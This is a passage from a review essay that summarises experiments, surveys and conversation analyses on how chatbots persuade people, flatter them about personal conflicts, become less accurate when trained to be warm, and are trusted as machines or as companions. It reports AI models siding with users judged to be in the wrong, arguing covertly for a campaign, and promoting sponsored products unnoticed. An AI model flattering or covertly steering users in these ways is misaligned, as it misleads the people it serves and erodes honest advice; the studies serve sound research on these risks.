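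A label can have no effect because people already think the same of both sources. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) therefore tried to change what people believed about ChatGPT. They had it correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

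Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, when they saw the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, this is good evidence that seeming impartial helps an AI persuade.

The warning made ChatGPT seem less objective, but it also suggested that the program was biased against the participants' side. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion more than a message about bias in no particular direction, so people may object more to a hostile source than to an imperfect one. Even with the strongest warning, almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

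### What makes an AI persuasive

If the source matters so little, most of the effect must come from what the AI writes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the reader had less effect.

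The successful methods worked by getting the models to supply more information. They also made the models less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 claims. A person who responds to evidence, as the participants in the conspiracy experiments did, is therefore only partly protected from being misled, because an answer with more factual claims can be more convincing even if a smaller share of them are true.

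Providing information quickly also gives AI an advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Friendliness seems to add little to an AI's persuasiveness and may reduce it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that needed flood barriers, so that none of their 407 participants would already have an opinion about it. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks and decided whether to approve the budget. An AI assistant then gave them arguments against the experts' view. The arguments were the same for everyone, but some assistants added praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or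 hobbies.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or references to the participant's background reduced persuasion, but adding both restored it. Neither had a detectable effect on the budget decision. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that people may defer to an AI over an expert. But participants heard from the AI last and could question it, while the experts gave only a written assessment. Swapping the two roles would make the comparison fairer. The result for warmth does not have this problem, because all four assistants had the same advantages.

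### What disclosure laws assume

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, as an example of similar interest in the United States. If such rules are meant to protect people from undue influence, they depend on people being more careful once they know that the source is a machine. The machine heuristic suggests that knowing this could make people less careful.

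*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 UK adults, run in the week before Article 50 became applicable. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. Others saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

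| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label did not noticeably change how persuasive the chatbot was. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label added almost no information, since at least 98 percent of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without it.

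Knowing the chatbot's aim halved its effect. This seems to contradict *Just the facts*, in which people changed their minds even when they knew the AI wanted them to. One possible reason is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also learned that a campaign had told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing. They may also have felt freer to resist on a policy question, where people can accept the facts and still disagree. The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

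A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI could still protect people who would otherwise mistake them for humans. In the COVID-19 experiment, the AI's arguments were nearly twice as effective when people thought they came from a human. Such a rule could therefore weaken some covert campaigns, even if labeling an obvious chatbot as AI has no effect.

A parent asking a chatbot about sunscreen already knows that it is a program, and would learn more from a notice that a manufacturer had paid to influence the answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows why such a notice might matter, using two shopping experiments with 2,012 people. Moving sponsored products from a search page to a chat affected people's choices much less than telling the AI to promote those products. Most people did not notice the persuasion, and people whose AI had been told to promote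 products stood by their choices as often as people whose AI had not.

### Flattery about personal conflicts

A persuasive chatbot tries to change someone's mind, while a sycophantic one strengthens what the person already thinks. If the parent has quarrelled with a grandmother about the sunscreen and asks who was right, a chatbot that always sides with its user will say the parent was, and that answer is hard to disprove by checking facts.

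Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models side with people who are judged to be in the wrong. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51 percent of cases on average. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

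The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of such a post and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The table shows how the supportive reply changed their answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one:

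| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with varied source (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the supportive AI more. In the live chat, ratings of its ability rose by 8 percent and ratings of its integrity by 9 percent. Participants were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

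These figures compare flattery with criticism, not with a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people who backed down when the AI criticised them. In the live chat, the researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had independently judged these real conflicts, so some users who felt they were in the right may have been correct. The experiments with imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because the forum had found the original posters at fault.

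Flattery affected people's judgement as much in a neutral, machine-like reply as in a warm one that sounded like a close friend. The effect was also as strong when people thought another person had written the reply, although they considered the supposed human more trustworthy than the AI. This matches the results on policy messages, where people's opinion of the source also had little to do with how much it influenced them.

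Many participants thought the flattering AI was impartial. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that some called it "objective" or "fair", or praised it for an "honest assessment". Participants used such words about as often for the flattering AI as for the critical one, so they did not seem to notice that the flattering one was taking their side.

In the experiment with different sources, flattery also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. That fits the machine heuristic, but the pattern held for both human and AI advisers. People may also have judged the adviser more objective after getting a verdict they liked.

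One way to test whether this belief matters is to warn people about flattery. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made the chatbot seem slightly less objective (d = −0.11) and less trustworthy. But people who saw this warning felt just as right about the conflict and were no more willing to repair it.

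The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see an AI but not how it influences them. The warning may have been too weak, however. If a fall of one standard deviation in perceived objectivity made people feel half a standard deviation less in the right, a fall of 0.11 standard deviations would reduce that feeling by only about 0.06, and the researchers had planned the experiment to detect effects of 0.15 or more. The warning also did not change how far people felt understood and cared for, so if flattery works mainly through that feeling, a warning about accuracy would not address the cause.

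### Models trained to be warm

Companies that make a chatbot friendlier may change what it tells people as well as its tone.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real conversations in which they had rewritten the AI's replies to sound warmer. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions.

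The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A tired parent who tells the model that the cream is surely fine for a four-month-old could be doing both.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of mathematics and, with one exception, of broad knowledge, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

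No people took part in the main tests, so the study does not show whether users believe the extra errors. But warmth could cause harm even if it doesn't affect trust. Suppose users follow half of the wrong answers they get, however friendly the chatbot is. If the original model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and the warm one gets 27 wrong, users will follow 13 or 14 errors instead of 10. An experiment that showed everyone the same wrong answers in two tones would find no difference between the tones.

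### Agreement in a neutral tone

Agreement and friendliness often come together, but a chatbot can agree with its user in the style of a technical report. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated the two in an experiment with 224 Americans. Participants discussed self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Afterwards, participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

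| Tone | Presented both sides | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

The neutral chatbot seemed more authentic when it agreed with people, but the one that complimented them seemed less authentic when it agreed. People who found a chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. People may take agreement for an independent judgement when it comes without compliments, but see it as an attempt to please when it comes with them.

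The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each version had only about 56 users, and users rated the complimentary versions 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones, a small difference. The conversations also did not change people's average opinion of self-driving cars, so the study is more about trust than persuasion.

In the first of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments, flattery raised people's trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when the AI's style was machine-like. The regression implies an increase of only about 0.04 points (0.61 − 0.57) when the style was humanlike, though the evidence for a difference between the two styles is borderline.

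These results suggest how the two reasons for trust could work together. When a friend takes the parent's side against the grandmother, the parent may be pleased but also suspect that the friend is just being kind. A program that seems to have no feelings has no obvious reason to be kind, so its agreement can be as pleasant as a friend's and still seem impartial. If so, a chatbot would mislead its users most by flattering them without sounding friendly.

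So far, the evidence that people give more weight to agreement from an impartial machine concerns trust, not what they go on to believe or do. If they did give it more weight, the same flattering reply should have influenced them more when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, and it did not. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues' participants may not have seen the AI as more impartial, since they trusted the human's integrity more.

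No single experiment has yet combined everything needed to test whether the two reasons work together. Such an experiment would vary whether a live chatbot agrees, disagrees or stays neutral, whether its tone is warm or plain, and whether participants have just seen evidence that it is impartial or biased. It would also include questions with known answers, such as whether the FDA's finding on bemotrizinol covers a four-month-old, to distinguish harmful agreement from correct agreement. If the two reasons do work together, people should follow a wrong but agreeable answer most often when the chatbot's tone is plain and they believe it is impartial, and evidence of bias should remove much of that advantage. If people simply like being told they are right, neither the tone nor the evidence should make much difference.

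## Surveys, long-term studies and records of real use

Most experiments on trust in chatbots last minutes, and the researchers choose the chatbot. Surveys, longer trials and records of real conversations can show whether the two kinds of trust also appear in ordinary life. But surveys measure how much people say they trust a chatbot, which only partly predicted whether they took its advice in the ChatGPT quiz, and conversation records rarely show what people do afterwards. Outside a trial, people also choose their own chatbots. A lonely person may pick a warm chatbot because they want a companion, so their attachment to it would not show that warmth causes attachment.

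### Do the two kinds of trust separate?

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, looked for the structure of trust by finding out which statements about AI people tend to answer in similar ways. They gave 72 statements to 1,546 people in China and the United States, kept 22, and checked the pattern with another 1,426 people. The statements fell into four groups:

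- Competence trust, such as "The AI is reliable".
- Affective trust, such as "AI is my close friend".
- Benevolence and integrity, such as the belief that an AI would keep a confidence.
- Perceived risk, such as "The AI is deceptive".

Competence trust and affective trust are different attitudes, but people who have one usually have the other. Their correlation was 0.59, so each accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in the other. Perceived risk was much more closely linked to competence trust (0.60) than to affective trust (0.27), so how close someone feels to an AI is a poor guide to whether they think it might deceive them.

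The researchers then sorted the second group of participants into six profiles:

| Profile | Share | Competence trust | Affective trust | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 53.7% | High | High | Low |
| Moderate Trusters | 24.7% | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Uncertain Distrusters | 7.4% | Medium | Low | Low |
| Rational Trusters | 6.0% | High | Low | Low |
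| Full-Spectrum Distrusters | 4.6% | Low | Low | High |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.7% | High | High | High |

Only the Rational Trusters and Uncertain Distrusters, 13.4 percent of the sample, clearly trusted AI's competence more than they felt close to it. No profile had the opposite pattern. Perhaps people rarely feel close to a chatbot they think is incompetent, or perhaps people who like AI agree with anything favourable about it. Such general enthusiasm could explain the largest group's answers, but a habit of agreeing with every statement could not, because members of that group rejected the statements about risk.

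The survey also can't show how common the machine heuristic is, because none of the 22 statements is about impartiality. A Rational Truster might believe the sunscreen answer because machines seem unbiased, or because the chatbot's earlier answers turned out to be right.

### What people think they are dealing with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…", which let people use their own words rather than respond to researchers' statements. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent) and an assistant (8 percent). Only 3 percent named a teacher and 2 percent a friend. But the question was about how AI works, which invites mechanical comparisons, so some people who compared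 AI to a calculator may still have treated their chatbot as a friend.

The researchers used language models to score each metaphor. One model scored humanlikeness by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Another scored warmth and competence by comparing the metaphor with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

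Heyselaar suggested, after repeating the computer tutor experiment, that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If so, humanlike metaphors should have become rarer. But *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their relationship-seeking behaviour towards users rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. People may have described AI as more humanlike because chatbots had started to behave more like humans.

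People who described AI with warmer or more competent metaphors tended to trust it more. Warmth and competence each predicted trust about as well as how often a person used AI, while humanlikeness was a weaker predictor. With these scores and the type of metaphor, the researchers could explain 21 percent of the variation in trust, up from 12 percent. The scoring was crude, and counted "It grinds my gears" as warm. Random errors of this kind usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, so the true correlations may be stronger. They don't show that metaphors affect trust, however, since people who already trust AI may choose kinder metaphors.

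Some users think a chatbot is a person. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 92 American women who had exchanged text messages with HeartBot, a program that taught them about heart attacks using messages the researchers had written. HeartBot gave its name but did not say it was an AI. Afterwards, 34 percent of the women thought they had been texting a human.

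Only a woman's rating of how humanlike the messages were predicted this mistake. Her age, education, previous use of chatbots and attitude to AI in healthcare made no detectable difference. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale multiplied the odds of thinking HeartBot was human by 2.37. If 30 percent of the women at one score made the mistake, the model would predict about 50 percent among similar women one point higher.

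This result is partly circular, because a woman who believed she had texted a human would naturally call the messages humanlike. The mistake had no clear link, however, with how effective the women found the messages. Those who thought HeartBot was human gave an average rating of 5.9 out of 7, and the others gave 5.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small study.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

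Kirk and colleagues also tested how using a warmer or colder chatbot for a month affects people. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or taking an interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned each participant to one.

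This table shows how much higher people scored the relationship-seeking versions than the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

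The confidence interval for helpfulness runs from −1.9 to +2.3, so a real difference of more than about two points is unlikely. Even after weeks of use, people felt closer to a warm chatbot but did not find it more useful, which extends the findings of the short experiments on humanlike design.

The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. People found them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. People also came to feel less understood, and sadder at the end of conversations. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study.

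The reliance score combined wanting to talk to the chatbot about problems, acting on its advice and using its information. Warmth may have raised only the first. The score also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so the increase is not evidence of overreliance.

The topic of the conversations affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed UK policy, and the gap grew during the month. This is partly to be expected, since policy debates give people little advice to act on.

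A second trial, by a team from MIT and OpenAI, compared ways of talking to ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke to a version with either a neutral or an emotionally expressive voice. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice were less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed.

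This comparison is less reliable than it seems because it adjusts for time spent with ChatGPT. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, and those who spent longer with ChatGPT were generally more dependent on it. If the voice caused people to talk for longer, the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect on dependence.

The two trials measured different kinds of dependence, which may explain why their findings on personal conversations seem to disagree. In the ChatGPT trial, people asked to discuss personal subjects became slightly less dependent than people who could discuss anything. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, whereas Kirk's reliance score covered bringing it problems and using its answers. A parent who asks a chatbot about every rash relies on it in Kirk's sense, but might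 not miss it if it were gone.

Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it. They measured trust only at the end of the month-long study, so they can't show whether it grew during that time or came before the dependence. People may come to trust a chatbot because they rely on it for comfort, or they may turn to it for comfort because they already trust it.

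### Using AI without trusting it

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that people often keep using a chatbot after they stop trusting it. Both explanations of trust seem to imply the opposite. In 2025 they interviewed 51 people, most of them daily chatbot users, in homes and offices in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants had also kept video diaries. Many felt that AI had made them more capable, and this mattered more to them than its mistakes. One business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including escaping a religious cult.

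A chatbot gave Sal, a medical student, investment advice that included an invented figure. This did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional theories of trust are not enough to explain how people use chatbots. But Sal noticed the false figure only after a long conversation, so he had relied on the chatbot's answer while reading it, even though he later said he had never trusted it.

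The study included only daily users, so it missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience and can't show how often mistakes drive people away. Participants may also have been wrong to feel more capable. One woman credited AI with reversing her prediabetes, but the researchers studied what participants believed and did not test whether AI had caused the improvement.

The interviews suggest why some people treat a chatbot as a companion and others as a tool. The woman with prediabetes, who called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a secure life and many friends, used AI mainly for work and saw it strictly as a tool. Beacock and colleagues found more generally that people with unpredictable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters. If the pattern holds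 in larger studies, the user's circumstances may matter as much as the chatbot's design.

### Deference and attachment in real conversations

Conversation records let researchers study trust in AI without relying on people to say whether they trust it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. It separately coded whether users treated Claude as an authority, were attached to it or depended on it.

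One Claude model filtered out conversations where these problems were very unlikely, such as technical help. Another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For authority, "you're the expert on this" counted as mild and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as severe. For attachment, "you understand me better than anyone" counted as moderate. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

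| What the model looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe attachment was about three times as common as severe deference, but this doesn't show that people trust chatbots more often as friends than as machines. A parent who believes the sunscreen answer because computers are accurate has no reason to type that, so the conversation would probably count as "none". Many severe cases of deference were also very personal. Some users called Claude "Master" or "Daddy", which suggests they didn't see it as an impartial machine.

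The model also made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations flagged for deference and found that Claude's most common role was expert or mentor. In the second most common, users made Claude call them "Master" or act as a servant, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model and a human could still often disagree about which cases are severe.

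The records contain some evidence of harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that did not reflect their values. Often they had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, these signs of harm were more common when the user was more deferential or more attached. Deference and attachment may not be the cause, because someone in a crisis may be more likely to defer to a chatbot, become attached to it and make decisions they regret.

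These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report what happened. If a parent put the cream on a four-month-old after a wrong answer, the conversation would usually not show it. Users' ratings don't reliably reveal these harms either. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower when users had done something they regretted, but people who had adopted a false belief still tended to approve of the conversation that led them to it.
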